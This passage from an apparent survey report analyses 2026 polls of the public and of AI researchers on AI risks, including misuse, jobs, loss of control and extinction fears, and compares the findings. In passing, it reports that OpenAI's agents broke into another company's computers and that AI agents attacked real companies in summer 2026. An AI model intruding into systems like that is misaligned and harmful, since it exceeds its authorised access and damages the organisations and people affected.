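Opinion about how far away AGI is may have shifted since then. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. Of those surveyed, 22.3 percent said that AGI already existed, and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. The survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, a lower standard than Field's. Slightly over half still thought that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. The margin of error would be almost 10 percentage points even for a random sample, and there is no indication that this sample was random.

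Almost 40 percent of these researchers wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Most saw the main risks in how people would use AI and in its effects on society. The idea that a self-improving AI could become a major risk to humanity within five years seemed very plausible to 30.4 percent, somewhat plausible to 33.3 percent, and not at all plausible to 7.8 percent. Even so, 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

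## Opinion polls of the public

Most Americans worry both that people will use AI to do harm and that AI will do harm on its own, but more of them worry about misuse by people. AI researchers ranked the two dangers in the same order in Grace's fourth survey. Polls of the public can show which risks people fear, whether that fear has grown, and how much it matters to them compared with their other concerns, but they can't show on their own whether the public or AI researchers worry more.

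### People or machines

When Quinnipiac University Poll published its AI poll on 30 September 2026, the news was full of stories about rogue agents and calls for a slowdown. In the poll, 73 percent of adults were concerned about human survival, including 38 percent who were very concerned. When asked to choose, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to do harm, while 33 percent worried more about autonomous agents. If respondents had simply repeated what was in the news, more of them would probably have chosen autonomous agents.

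The choice slightly favored "humans using AI to do harm", which covers fraudsters, terrorists, hostile armies and unscrupulous companies. People can believe these threats exist without knowing anything about AI. A third of the country is a large share to choose autonomous agents, since many respondents had probably first heard of them that summer.

CBS News and the polling company YouGov found the same order of concern without making respondents choose between the two risks. They surveyed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a majority worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger majority worried that people would use the models to harm others.

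A *Politico* poll of more than 2,000 adults that month asked about the chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, without specifying how. About two-thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance, 17 percent were "almost certain" that it could, and 22 percent saw a very small chance or none. Landymore (2026) reported these results under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, but a person can see a moderate chance of something without being terrified of it. When YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adults a list of feelings about AI that spring, 54 percent chose "cautious" and 23 percent chose "scared". The 17 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because someone may be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still think it unlikely.

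Few polls ask about national security as defence officials understand the term. Gallup ran one in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank that continues the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43 percent thought it very likely. Only 37 percent expected AI to improve national security, compared with about 60 percent who expected it to improve scientific research.

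The question covers a long period, twenty years, and sets no minimum size for an attack. A foreign intelligence service that used a chatbot to write phishing emails would arguably already count. The poll is good evidence that Americans expect hostile states to misuse AI, but it doesn't show how serious an attack they have in mind, which could be anything from a stolen password to a citywide blackout.

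### Which harms worry people most

YouGov's spring poll had the most detailed list of harms, with fifteen items. YouGov showed each respondent ten of them, chosen at random, and asked about the end of the human race in a separate question. The table shows some of the results.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
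| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 18% |
| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 23% |
| Power concentrated in technology companies | 46% | 28% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Criminal activities | 39% | 30% |
| Reinforcement of societal biases | 37% | 28% |
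| The end of the human race | 18% | 27% |

The list helps to explain what Americans mean when they say they worry about people using AI to do harm. Deepfakes and propaganda are near the top, while weapons and crime, the forms of misuse that AI-risk specialists and security officials discuss most, are near the bottom. The difference is mostly in how strongly people worry, since 72 percent were at least somewhat concerned about weapons. Familiarity may explain it, because far more people have seen a fake video than a weapon that AI helped to design.

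Concern about loss of control similarly depends on the form it takes. Fifty-seven percent were very concerned about a decline in human oversight, which can happen gradually as offices let software decide who gets a loan or a hospital bed. Only 18 percent were very concerned about extinction. The American public seems closer to Weizenbaum, who feared that people would hand over their decisions, than to Bostrom.

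People also expect AI to hurt the country more than it hurts them. In the same poll, 64 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in the United States, but only 36 percent of people with jobs were concerned about losing their own or having their hours or pay cut. The Wisconsin survey found the same gap between risks to society and risks to oneself.

An October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked what the government should do about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so of competing with China. In the CBS poll, however, most people thought the United States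 must develop AI faster than China. Both results can be right, because people can easily agree that their country should be ahead without considering it a high priority.

Support for stopping AI depends heavily on the other options in the poll. *Politico* found that 48 percent favoured pausing development over continuing it for the sake of the benefits. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent chose to slow down. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Some of *Politico*'s 48 percent would presumably have been content with a slowdown if the pollsters had offered one.

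### Whether fear has risen

Most pollsters ask a question about AI only once, which is why Our World in Data calls long-run comparable data rare. Comparing answers to different questions can easily produce a false trend. In June 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans about machines that could do almost all economically relevant work better than people. Thirty-four percent expected the effects to be bad on balance, including 12 percent who chose an "extremely bad" option that mentioned human extinction. In May 2023 a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent thought AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac's figure in 2026 was 73 percent.

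These three numbers measure different things, so they do not by themselves show a steep rise in concern. Zhang and Dafoe asked whether the effects of AI would be good or bad on balance, Reuters/Ipsos asked whether a threat was possible, and Quinnipiac asked how much a potential threat concerned people. The same person could have given the more pessimistic answer to Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac and still have expected AI to do more good than harm.

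Since 2023, YouGov has asked Americans, in almost the same words each time, how concerned they are that AI will "cause the end of the human race".

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The April 2023 figure comes from an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, and the next figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). MarketingProfs reported the late 2024 figure, and YouGov (2025) published both 2025 figures.

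Concern in this series was high in the months after ChatGPT and the pause letter, fell while no disaster occurred, and then recovered. It rose nine points between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, which brought it no higher than it was in April 2023. The recent polls each have a margin of error of about 3.8 points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is about 3.8 × √2, or 5.4 points. The nine-point rise is therefore probably real, but the two-point change after June 2025 could easily be chance.

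One participant in the forum discussion thought the wording probably biased the answers. That is plausible, because indifference sounds a little callous when a question mentions the end of the human race and asks how concerned people are. But the same wording should bias answers in much the same direction every year, so it distorts the level of concern more than the trend.

On other questions that YouGov repeated, concern rose in early 2025 and then levelled off. The share of Americans who expected AI's effects on society to be negative rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025, and was 46 percent in spring 2026. Between March and June 2025, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58 to 63 percent, and the share who were very concerned about a decrease in face-to-face contact rose from 41 to 46 percent. In spring 2026 these shares were 63 and 47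 percent. These two very different worries both rose by five points, which suggests a general change of mood, or a slightly gloomier sample in June, more than a reaction to any particular danger.

Workers' fear for their own jobs has hardly changed, even as more people have come to expect job losses overall. In July 2023, 35 percent of workers were concerned about losing work or hours to AI, and the share has stayed between 34 and 36 percent in every poll reported since. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

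Pew has the longest annual series, based on a question about how the growing use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, rose to 52 percent in 2023, and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. For the 2026 survey, Pew polled 3,488 adults in late June, shortly before OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers.

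The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed flat between 2023 and 2026, but it changed considerably within some age groups. It rose from 42 percent to 55 percent among adults under 30 and fell from 59 percent to 47 percent among those aged 50 to 64.

The events of summer 2026 seem to have changed some answers and not others. In September, 53 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents said AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, little changed from March. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, about the same share of Americans said in October 2026 as in August 2025 that AI could get out of control. But YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll for *The Economist* on 18–21 September, reported a rapid rise in concern.

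These results are compatible, because people who already believe AI is dangerous can become more alarmed without changing their answer to a yes-or-no question. Suppose that in both years 70 out of 100 people think AI could get out of control, but the number who call its risks very serious grows from 30 to 45. A poll that asks whether AI could get out of control will show no change, while one that asks how serious the risks are will show a rise of 15 points. The starting dates also matter, since Reuters/Ipsos took its first measurement in August 2025, after the increase that YouGov recorded that spring.

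### Party, age and use of AI

Much of the recent rise in fear of extinction seems to have been on the political left. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about it rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. In the Economist/YouGov poll that month, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 percent of independents and 29 percent of Republicans.

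Trump dismissed fear of AI as a hoax in the week that poll began, but this may not explain the difference, because other polls from the same fortnight found smaller ones. *Politico* found that 70 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 60 percent of Trump's saw at least a moderate chance of AI destroying humanity, and the same share of each group was almost certain that it could. CBS found that views did not closely follow age or party. The parties may therefore disagree less about whether a catastrophe could happen than about how serious the risks are, a judgement that implies something should be done.

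Polls disagree about whether younger or older Americans are more concerned about the pace of AI development. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including 79 percent of those aged 65 and over and 64 percent of those under 30 (YouGov 2026). The AP-NORC poll in October put the total at 64 percent and found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. Most of the gap between the totals probably comes from differences in the pollsters' samples and questions, not from Americans becoming less worried over a summer in which AI agents attacked real companies. The reversal by age may be partly real, since Pew also found that young people had grown more worried.

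In the May poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs that they or their families relied on. That was a larger share than among older adults, even though adults under 30 were the most likely to expect economic gains for everyone.

The evidence is mixed on whether fear of AI comes mainly from ignorance. In an earlier YouGov poll about threats to humanity, 63 percent of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end humanity, compared with 37 percent of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49 percent of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. But weekly users in June 2025 were also much more hopeful than other people, and 51 percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on society. Using AI may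 persuade people that it is powerful, which makes both the promise and the danger easier to believe. People who already think AI is important may also be more likely to start using it.

### Agreement and salience

People who agree that AI could end humanity may not think about it often. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Sixteen percent picked robots or artificial intelligence, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war, 34 percent for climate change, 26 percent for a pandemic and 22 percent for an asteroid. Two months earlier, 43 percent had said they were concerned that AI would cause extinction, so most people who worry about it apparently think other causes are more likely.

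Limiting respondents to three choices can also reverse a difference between groups. Democrats give more worried answers than Republicans to most questions about AI, but only 12 percent of Democrats picked AI, compared with 18 percent of Republicans. Most Democrats used one of their choices on climate change (56 percent, compared with 12 percent of Republicans).

Polls that rank separately rated fears give different results. Every year, Chapman University in California asks Americans how afraid they are of each item on a long list. In April 2026, 51.9 percent of 1,221 adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third, behind corrupt officials (61.1 percent) and American involvement in another world war (58 percent). Harm to the economy from AI ranked seventh. AI was in the top ten for the first time, as the Greek news report *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη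 μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, from Gazzetta, said in its title. But the researchers had never asked these questions about AI before, so the result does not show that fear of AI has increased. Because people rated each fear separately, the ranking shows how many people shared a fear when asked about it, not how prominent it was in their minds.

Open questions are a better test of what people think about without prompting. In 2025 Pew asked the 57 percent of adults who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why. The most common reason was the "erosion of human skills and connections", according to Pew Research Center's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*. In YouGov's 2026 interviews, the second most common topic was whether people could trust what AI told or showed them. When members of the public think about AI, they often think first of people who stop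 writing, thinking or talking to each other, a societal disruption that rarely appears in open letters or security briefings.

Many people say they fear extinction from AI, but this fear has little political effect because the issue has low salience. In Jain's poll, nearly all the voters who called extinction from AI likely still put two other issues first. One participant in the forum discussion cited climate change as a precedent, saying that over half of young people in one survey thought it doomed humanity, yet Europe's green parties had not seen a huge surge in support. But salience can change quickly when a danger affects people's own lives. AI is already a local issue where companies want to build data centres, and candidates can win votes on those disputes without mentioning extinction.

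### Other countries

Australians seem to rank the risks differently from Americans. For the Survey Assessing Risks from AI, Alexander Saeri, Michael Noetel and Jessica Graham of the University of Queensland and Ready Research asked 1,141 Australian adults in early 2024 about ten possible harms. The respondents were most concerned about AI that acts unsafely, misuse such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and lost jobs. They were least concerned about surveillance and biased decisions. Bias also came last in YouGov's American list, but surveillance did not. About eight in ten Australians agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, whose wording the survey repeated. This probably overstates how much they think about the subject, because it is easy to agree with a statement that famous scientists have signed.

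A face-to-face poll of 1,002 adults in Bulgaria in October 2026 found much more concern about jobs when it asked about them directly. Fakti.bg's *76% of Bulgarians expect artificial intelligence to change their lives and work* (2026) reports that 75 percent saw a threat to jobs over the next five years when asked directly, but only 44 percent named job losses among their biggest concerns about AI. False information and manipulation followed at 24 percent, misuse of personal data at 17 percent, and loss of human control over important decisions at 15 percent.

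In an online survey of 1,800 Russian adults on 3–6 November 2026, 18 percent said that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely justified, 41 percent said they were probably justified, and 31 percent thought them exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026) gives the total who considered the fears justified as over 60 percent, though the two figures add up to 59. Older people were more likely to call the fears justified, at 68 percent of those over 60 compared with 49 percent of those under 30. Respondents who called the fears justified did not necessarily feel them themselves.

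Multi-country surveys are mostly about AI in general or its effect on work, so they provide little evidence about security concerns. In spring 2025 Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. Across countries, the median share who were more concerned than excited was 34 percent, ranging from 16 percent in South Korea to 50 percent in Italy and the United States. Polls of Americans are therefore a poor guide to public opinion elsewhere, even in other rich countries that use a lot of AI.

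Chinese respondents are usually among the most optimistic about AI. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83 percent of them thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its online samples in China are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Klement's *AI* describes a newer study of about 64,000 people in 32 countries, in which people in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil tended to expect AI to make their jobs easier, while Western Europeans and Canadians were more sceptical. People who trusted their government were less likely to see AI as a threat, because they expected the government to protect them from the consequences. These results do not show how Chinese citizens feel about AI-designed weapons or loss of control, since people who welcome AI at work may still fear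 its military use.

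## Surveys that put the same questions to experts and the public

Separate surveys of the public and of researchers usually use different questions, so it is hard to tell whether differences in the results come from the questions or the respondents. A few research teams have addressed this by asking both groups the same questions. They found that experts and the public disagree much more about what AI is good for than about the harm it could do. Experts may even be more worried than the public about some security risks.

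### Whom the studies count as experts

The best-known American comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025. Pew drew its experts from the programmes of 21 AI conferences held in 2023 and 2024, and kept those who lived in the United States and said their work or research related to AI. The conferences covered business, policy and ethics as well as engineering, so the experts could include a speaker on discrimination law as well as someone who trains models.

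Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany asked academic experts and members of the German public about 71 imagined developments in AI. The study later appeared in *AI & Society*, according to PsyPost. The study's abstract lists 1,110 members of the public, but the team recruited 1,354 people and excluded 254, which leaves 1,100.

In a 2025 article, Luye Bao, Mikhaila Calice and Dominique Brossard compared scientists with the American public. Bao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes what appears to be the same survey of scientists. Bao searched a database of journal articles for AI terms and wrote to the corresponding authors at American institutions.

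The largest of the four studies, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), comes from University College London. The team emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020, and took some of its questions from two surveys of the British public.

| Study | Experts | Number of experts | Public | When the experts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
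| Pew | Authors and speakers at AI conferences, U.S. only | 1,013 | 5,410 American adults | August–October 2024 |
| Aachen | Academic AI researchers, mostly in Germany | 119 | 1,100 German adults | By August 2025 |
| Bao, Calice and Brossard | Authors of journal articles on AI, U.S. only | 2,352 | A separate survey of Americans | March–April 2022 |
| London | Authors of AI papers in 92 countries | 4,260 | British adults, from 2023 surveys | June–July 2024 |

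Some of the people these surveys counted as experts had limited expertise in AI. In the Aachen study, 11 of the 119 said they had only basic knowledge of AI and 51 called themselves well-informed, so fewer than half described themselves as experts or recognised authorities. Their median experience was five years. Fewer than half of the scientists in Bao's survey were in computer or information science, and many of the others applied AI in medicine, biology or engineering. About one in twenty said their work wasn't related to AI.

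Most of the experts in these samples also worked outside companies. In London, 77 percent were at universities or research organisations, and in Bao's survey only 16.5 percent were industry scientists or engineers. The four studies therefore compare the public mainly with academic technologists. They provide little evidence about the staff of frontier AI companies, and none of them sampled AI-risk specialists as a group.

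Response rates were low where the teams recorded them. Bao's was 8 percent. The London team reports 7.6 percent, but this counts everyone who started the survey. The team analysed answers from 4,260 people, 4.3 percent of those it emailed. Pew did not weight its experts' answers and warns that the results describe only the experts who responded.

The London comparison has a further weakness, since it sets researchers from around the world in 2024 against British adults in 2023. The team found that its British researchers did not differ markedly from the others on any major issue. That addresses the difference in country but not the year between the surveys, which was long enough for both groups to have become more familiar with chatbots.

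### The harms that worry both groups

Pew asked experts and the public how concerned they were about several specific effects of AI. They differed most on job losses from AI, with 56 percent of the public and 25 percent of experts extremely or very concerned. On the loss of human connection, the figures were 57 percent of the public and 37 percent of experts.

Experts and the public had similar levels of concern about inaccurate information and bias. Seventy percent of experts and 66 percent of the public were highly concerned about people getting false information from AI, and 55 percent of both groups were highly concerned about biased decisions. The public worried more than experts about AI being used to impersonate people and about the misuse of personal data, but about two-thirds of experts were highly concerned about impersonation and six in ten about data misuse.

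Experts were less worried than the public about job losses overall, even though more of them thought AI could do the work. Pew Research Center found that 51 percent of experts thought today's AI could drive better than people, compared with 19 percent of the public. Sixty-two percent of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next twenty years, compared with 33 percent of the public. Across the whole economy, however, 39 percent of experts and 64 percent of the public expected fewer jobs. Many experts presumably think that people who lose one kind of work will find another.

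In an international survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers were given a list of ways in which AI could harm people's lives. They most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime, the same three that the British public had picked in 2023. The fourth most common choice was reduced social interaction among researchers and worse customer service among the public. This difference fits poorly with Pew's finding that the public worried more than experts about human connection, although rankings don't measure how strongly people felt.

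Bao found that scientists and the public perceived similar levels of risk from AI, which is unusual for a new technology. Bao notes that the public usually sees higher risks and lower benefits than scientists do, as it did with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and synthetic biology. In a 2007 comparison of views on nanotechnology, the public worried more about lost jobs and an arms race, while scientists worried more about pollution and long-term damage to health.

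Pew's list of concerns did not include weapons, hacking or loss of control. The London list included cybercrime, but that category covers everything from a stolen password to a disabled hospital. Agreement on these lists is good evidence that both groups worry about lies and fraud, but it can't show whether they also agree about the dangers that defence officials and AI-risk specialists discuss most.

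### What researchers wrote in their own words

The London survey also asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 answers by hand into about fifty categories, assigning each answer to up to three. For example, a hypothetical answer saying that criminals would use fake voices to rob pensioners while actors lost their jobs might count once each under fraud, misinformation and impact on jobs.

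The codes weren't designed to match the three families of risk, but most of those about harm can be sorted into them.

| Family | Codes, with the percentage of answers that received each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious use 10.6, manipulation 1.9, fraud 0.9 | 13.4 |
| Unintended behaviour | Bias 4.5, performance 4.0, alignment and control 4.0, existential risk 3.4, advanced AI 2.0, safety 1.6 | 19.5 |
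| Societal disruption | Jobs 7.1, general societal impacts 5.2, power concentration 3.9, inequality 3.8, deskilling 2.3, disempowerment 1.0, loss of creativity 1.0 | 24.3 |
| Could belong to more than one | "Misuse" 9.9, misinformation 8.8, privacy 4.0, security 1.2 | 23.9 |

Some answers received several codes, so each total is an upper limit on the share of researchers who named that family. For example, the true share for misuse is between 10.6 percent, the size of its biggest code, and 13.4 percent, the total. The double counting is probably modest, because four of the codes about how people use AI add up to 26.8 percent, and the London team reports that nearly 25 percent of answers received at least one of them.

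The order of the families depends on the fourth row. The London team defined "misuse" as incorrect or inappropriate use, which includes both a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much and a fraudster. But the example it quotes is about a powerful tool in "the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. If most answers under this code described deliberate misuse, up to 23.3 percent of researchers named misuse as this report defines it, about as many as named societal disruption. If misinformation also counts as misuse, because people usually create fake news on purpose, misuse comes first by a wide margin.

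Only 3.4 percent of the researchers' answers, from about 126 people, mentioned existential risk. More researchers worried about hype (5.1 percent) and the public's misunderstanding of AI (5.4 percent). O'Donovan and colleagues argue that these results correct the emphasis on extinction in public debate, and conclude that most researchers see AI as "normal technology" in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense.

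The first conclusion is fair, but 3.4 percent is a narrow measure of concern about powerful AI. It excludes answers about alignment and control, unspecified safety problems, superintelligent or sentient systems, and the disempowerment of humanity, which were counted in other categories. Together with existential risk, these categories account for up to 12 percent of answers, slightly more than malicious use. Even this broader figure counts only researchers for whom the worry came first.

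The London researchers' concerns varied somewhat with their beliefs about the future of AI. About half thought artificial general intelligence was inevitable, and 5 percent of that half named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who disagreed. Researchers who did not think it was inevitable were about five times as likely to worry about hype.

National security barely appeared in the answers. Security accounted for 1.2 percent of them, and the example the team quotes is about software vulnerabilities. Geopolitics, meaning international competition or conflict over AI, accounted for 0.2 percent, or about seven of 3,718 people. These figures somewhat understate concern about war, because the team could classify an answer about the armed forces as malicious use, as it did with one of its examples. Still, very few academic researchers think first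 of rivalry between states, the concern American intelligence agencies stress.

The earlier polls did not ask the British public this question, so there are no matching answers. The nearest equivalent is a Pew question to Americans who rated AI's risks as high. Their most common answer was the erosion of human skills and connections, while in London only 2.3 percent of researchers mentioned deskilling. The two questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the contrast suggests that experts and the public can look more alike when they choose from a fixed list than when they write their own answers.

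### War, crime and machines that turn on people

The Aachen study is the only one of the four that asked both groups about war and loss of control. Each participant saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a set of 71, about what AI would do within ten years. They rated how likely each one was, how risky for them personally, how harmful for society, how useful, and whether it would be good or bad if it came true.

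The team left the ratings of social harm out of its analysis because they correlated so closely with the ratings of personal risk. It converted the other ratings from a six-point scale to scores from −100 to +100, with zero as the midpoint. A likelihood score of 24 therefore means that people thought something slightly more likely than not. It doesn't mean a 24 percent chance. In the table, the experts' score comes first and the public's second.

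| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood | Risk | Benefit | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | 91 / 68 | 78 / 68 | −62 / −27 | −92 / −66 |
| determines warfare | 40 / 24 | 72 / 66 | 1 / −23 | −45 / −51 |
| supervises our behaviour in public | 71 / 55 | 62 / 46 | −1 / 4 | −51 / −22 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 / 18 | 44 / 57 | −33 / −24 | −51 / −46 |
| considers humans as a threat | −47 / −12 | 23 / 39 | −61 / −30 | −78 / −43 |
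| destroys humanity | −76 / −20 | 31 / 42 | −76 / −29 | −81 / −43 |

Across all 71 statements, experts saw less risk than the public did, with average scores of 19 and 35. But experts gave higher scores than the public for both likelihood and risk to several statements about people using AI against other people, covering criminal misuse, warfare and surveillance. The public gave higher scores for both to statements about AI escaping control or turning on humanity.

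Only some of these differences are reliable. Each of the 119 experts rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated each statement. The margin of error for an expert score is therefore roughly 25 points, or less where nearly all the experts agreed. The six-point difference in the perceived risk of warfare could easily be due to chance. The differences in likelihood for the last three statements, 35 to 56 points, are too large to be due to chance.

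The risk ratings are also ambiguous, because people could reasonably take the likelihood of an event into account. Experts gave the destruction of humanity a risk score of 31, far below the 65 they gave AI controlling what messages people receive. Presumably they rated extinction lower because they thought it was very unlikely, not because they thought it would be less harmful.

The question about overall value avoids this problem because respondents were told to assume that the development had happened. On this measure, the study's table of results shows that experts were more negative than the public about AI seeing humans as a threat and about AI destroying humanity, although the study's text describes the public as more negative.

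Strangely, the public also rated the end of humanity at only −43 on a scale that went down to −100. Some people may have answered carelessly. The typical member of the public finished in 9.8 minutes, which allows less than eight seconds for each of 75 ratings, and they also had several other sets of questions to answer. The team removed people who were extremely fast or failed an attention check, but many tired people would pass both tests. Careless answers bring an average closer to the middle of the scale, which may be one reason the public's scores varied less from statement to statement than the experts' did.

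The phrase "determines warfare" could mean anything from software that suggests targets to a machine that decides when a war begins. Experts and the public both thought it very risky, but they differed much more about its usefulness. Experts were neutral, while the public thought it more useless than useful.

Other evidence suggests that AI researchers are wary of the military. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers supported government spending on military AI much less than spending on AI in healthcare or education. Bao cites a 2020 comparison in which AI researchers trusted the military less than the public did, but trusted scientific associations and international institutions more. Surveys limited to how dangerous the technology is would miss this difference over who should have powerful AI.

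### The wider gap on benefits

The differences are much larger on questions about AI's benefits. In Pew's survey, 56 percent of experts said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Seventy-three percent of experts and 23 percent of the public expected a positive effect on how people do their jobs. Seventy-six percent of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24 percent of the public.

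In London, 87 percent of researchers thought that the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced the risks, compared with 57 percent of the British public. Nine percent of researchers and 28 percent of the public thought that the risks were greater. The gap was larger on the list of possible benefits, where fewer than 1 percent of researchers but 36 percent of the public said that AI could not improve people's lives at all.

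Pew found that 51 percent of the public but only 15 percent of experts felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Because this question measures only the balance between the two feelings, it can make people with bigger hopes appear less worried than they are. If two people are equally afraid of fake videos, but one also expects AI to cure her mother's illness, she will say she is more excited than concerned, and the other will say the opposite.

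Uncertainty among the public accounts for only a small part of the gap. A third of American adults were unsure whether AI would benefit or harm them, compared with 9 percent of experts. Among those who gave an opinion, 36 percent of the public and 84 percent of experts expected to benefit. "Don't know" answers matter more on another question in the London survey, which asked whether AI companies should need explicit permission to train models on people's work. Forty-seven percent of academic researchers and 37 percent of the public thought so, but 5 percent of the researchers and 25 percent of the public didn't know. Without those answers, support is about 49 percent in each group.

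Pew's experts were mostly men, and men were more optimistic about AI than women in both groups. This explains little of the gap between experts and the public, because even female experts were more optimistic than men in the public. Among experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women in the public.

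The two groups' views were closer on regulation and trust in companies. Fifty-six percent of experts and about six in ten adults worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Fifty-five percent of experts and 59 percent of the public had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Among experts, that share was 60 percent at universities and 39 percent in private companies, so trust in the companies varied more with an expert's employer than with whether someone was an expert. The London survey found a similar pattern, with researchers in firms more likely than others to think that the public worries too much about AI.

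### Why more scientists are ambivalent

People can see both great danger and great promise in AI, and an average score doesn't distinguish them from people who see little of either. Bao, Calice and Brossard therefore sorted respondents into types by their views of both the dangers and the promise. They used latent class analysis, a statistical method that Bao, Krause and colleagues had applied earlier in *Whose AI?* to a sample of 2,700 Americans.

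The method groups people whose answers follow a similar pattern. Respondents say how likely AI is to cause various good and bad results. For a given number of groups, a program then estimates how members of each group would tend to answer and calculates each respondent's most probable group. The researchers choose a number of groups that fits the data well, then name the groups. O'Donovan and colleagues give the percentages from the 2025 article.

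| Type | View of AI | Scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | High benefit, low risk | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent | High benefit, high risk | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Sceptical | Low benefit, high risk | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Ambiguous | Moderate benefit and risk | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Indifferent | Low benefit, low risk | 0.2% | 3.1% |

Ambivalence was almost twice as common among scientists because they were much more likely to see high benefits in AI. The ambivalent and positive groups, who both saw high benefits, made up 61.5 percent of scientists but only 25.6 percent of the public. Scientists were about as likely as the public to see high risk. The ambivalent and sceptical groups, who both saw high risk, made up 50.4 percent of scientists and 46.5 percent of the public. Most scientists who saw high risk also saw high benefits, while more than half of the members of the public who saw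 high risk saw little benefit.

The ambivalent scientists had strong expectations of both benefits and risks. Undecided people are more likely to be in the ambiguous group, the largest one among the public. The distinction matters to a politician who wants support for safety rules. Ambivalent scientists already think the risks are high, but they might oppose a rule that blocked medical research. Sceptics would lose little that they value under such a rule.

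The scientists answered in the spring of 2022, more than six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some may have been thinking of programs that read X-rays or recognise faces, and the percentages could look quite different today. The sorting also depends on which effects of AI the survey covered. More questions about weapons, for example, might have moved some scientists from the positive group to the ambivalent one.

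### How each group weighs risk against benefit

Brauner and colleagues tested whether experts and the public also give risk and benefit different weights when they decide whether AI is good or bad overall. They averaged each person's ratings and fitted an equation for each group that predicts the person's overall value for AI (*V*) from perceived risk (*R*) and perceived benefit (*B*). With scores running from −1 to +1, the equations are:

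- Experts: *V* = −0.101 − 0.195*R* + 0.623*B*
- Public: *V* = −0.036 − 0.361*R* + 0.703*B*

The number in front of *R* shows how much a person's overall opinion falls as perceived risk rises. It is almost twice as large for the public as for the experts. If perceived risk rose by 10 points, perceived benefit would have to rise by about 5 points to leave a member of the public's opinion unchanged, but by only about 3 points for an expert. The team concludes that experts give risk less weight than the public does.

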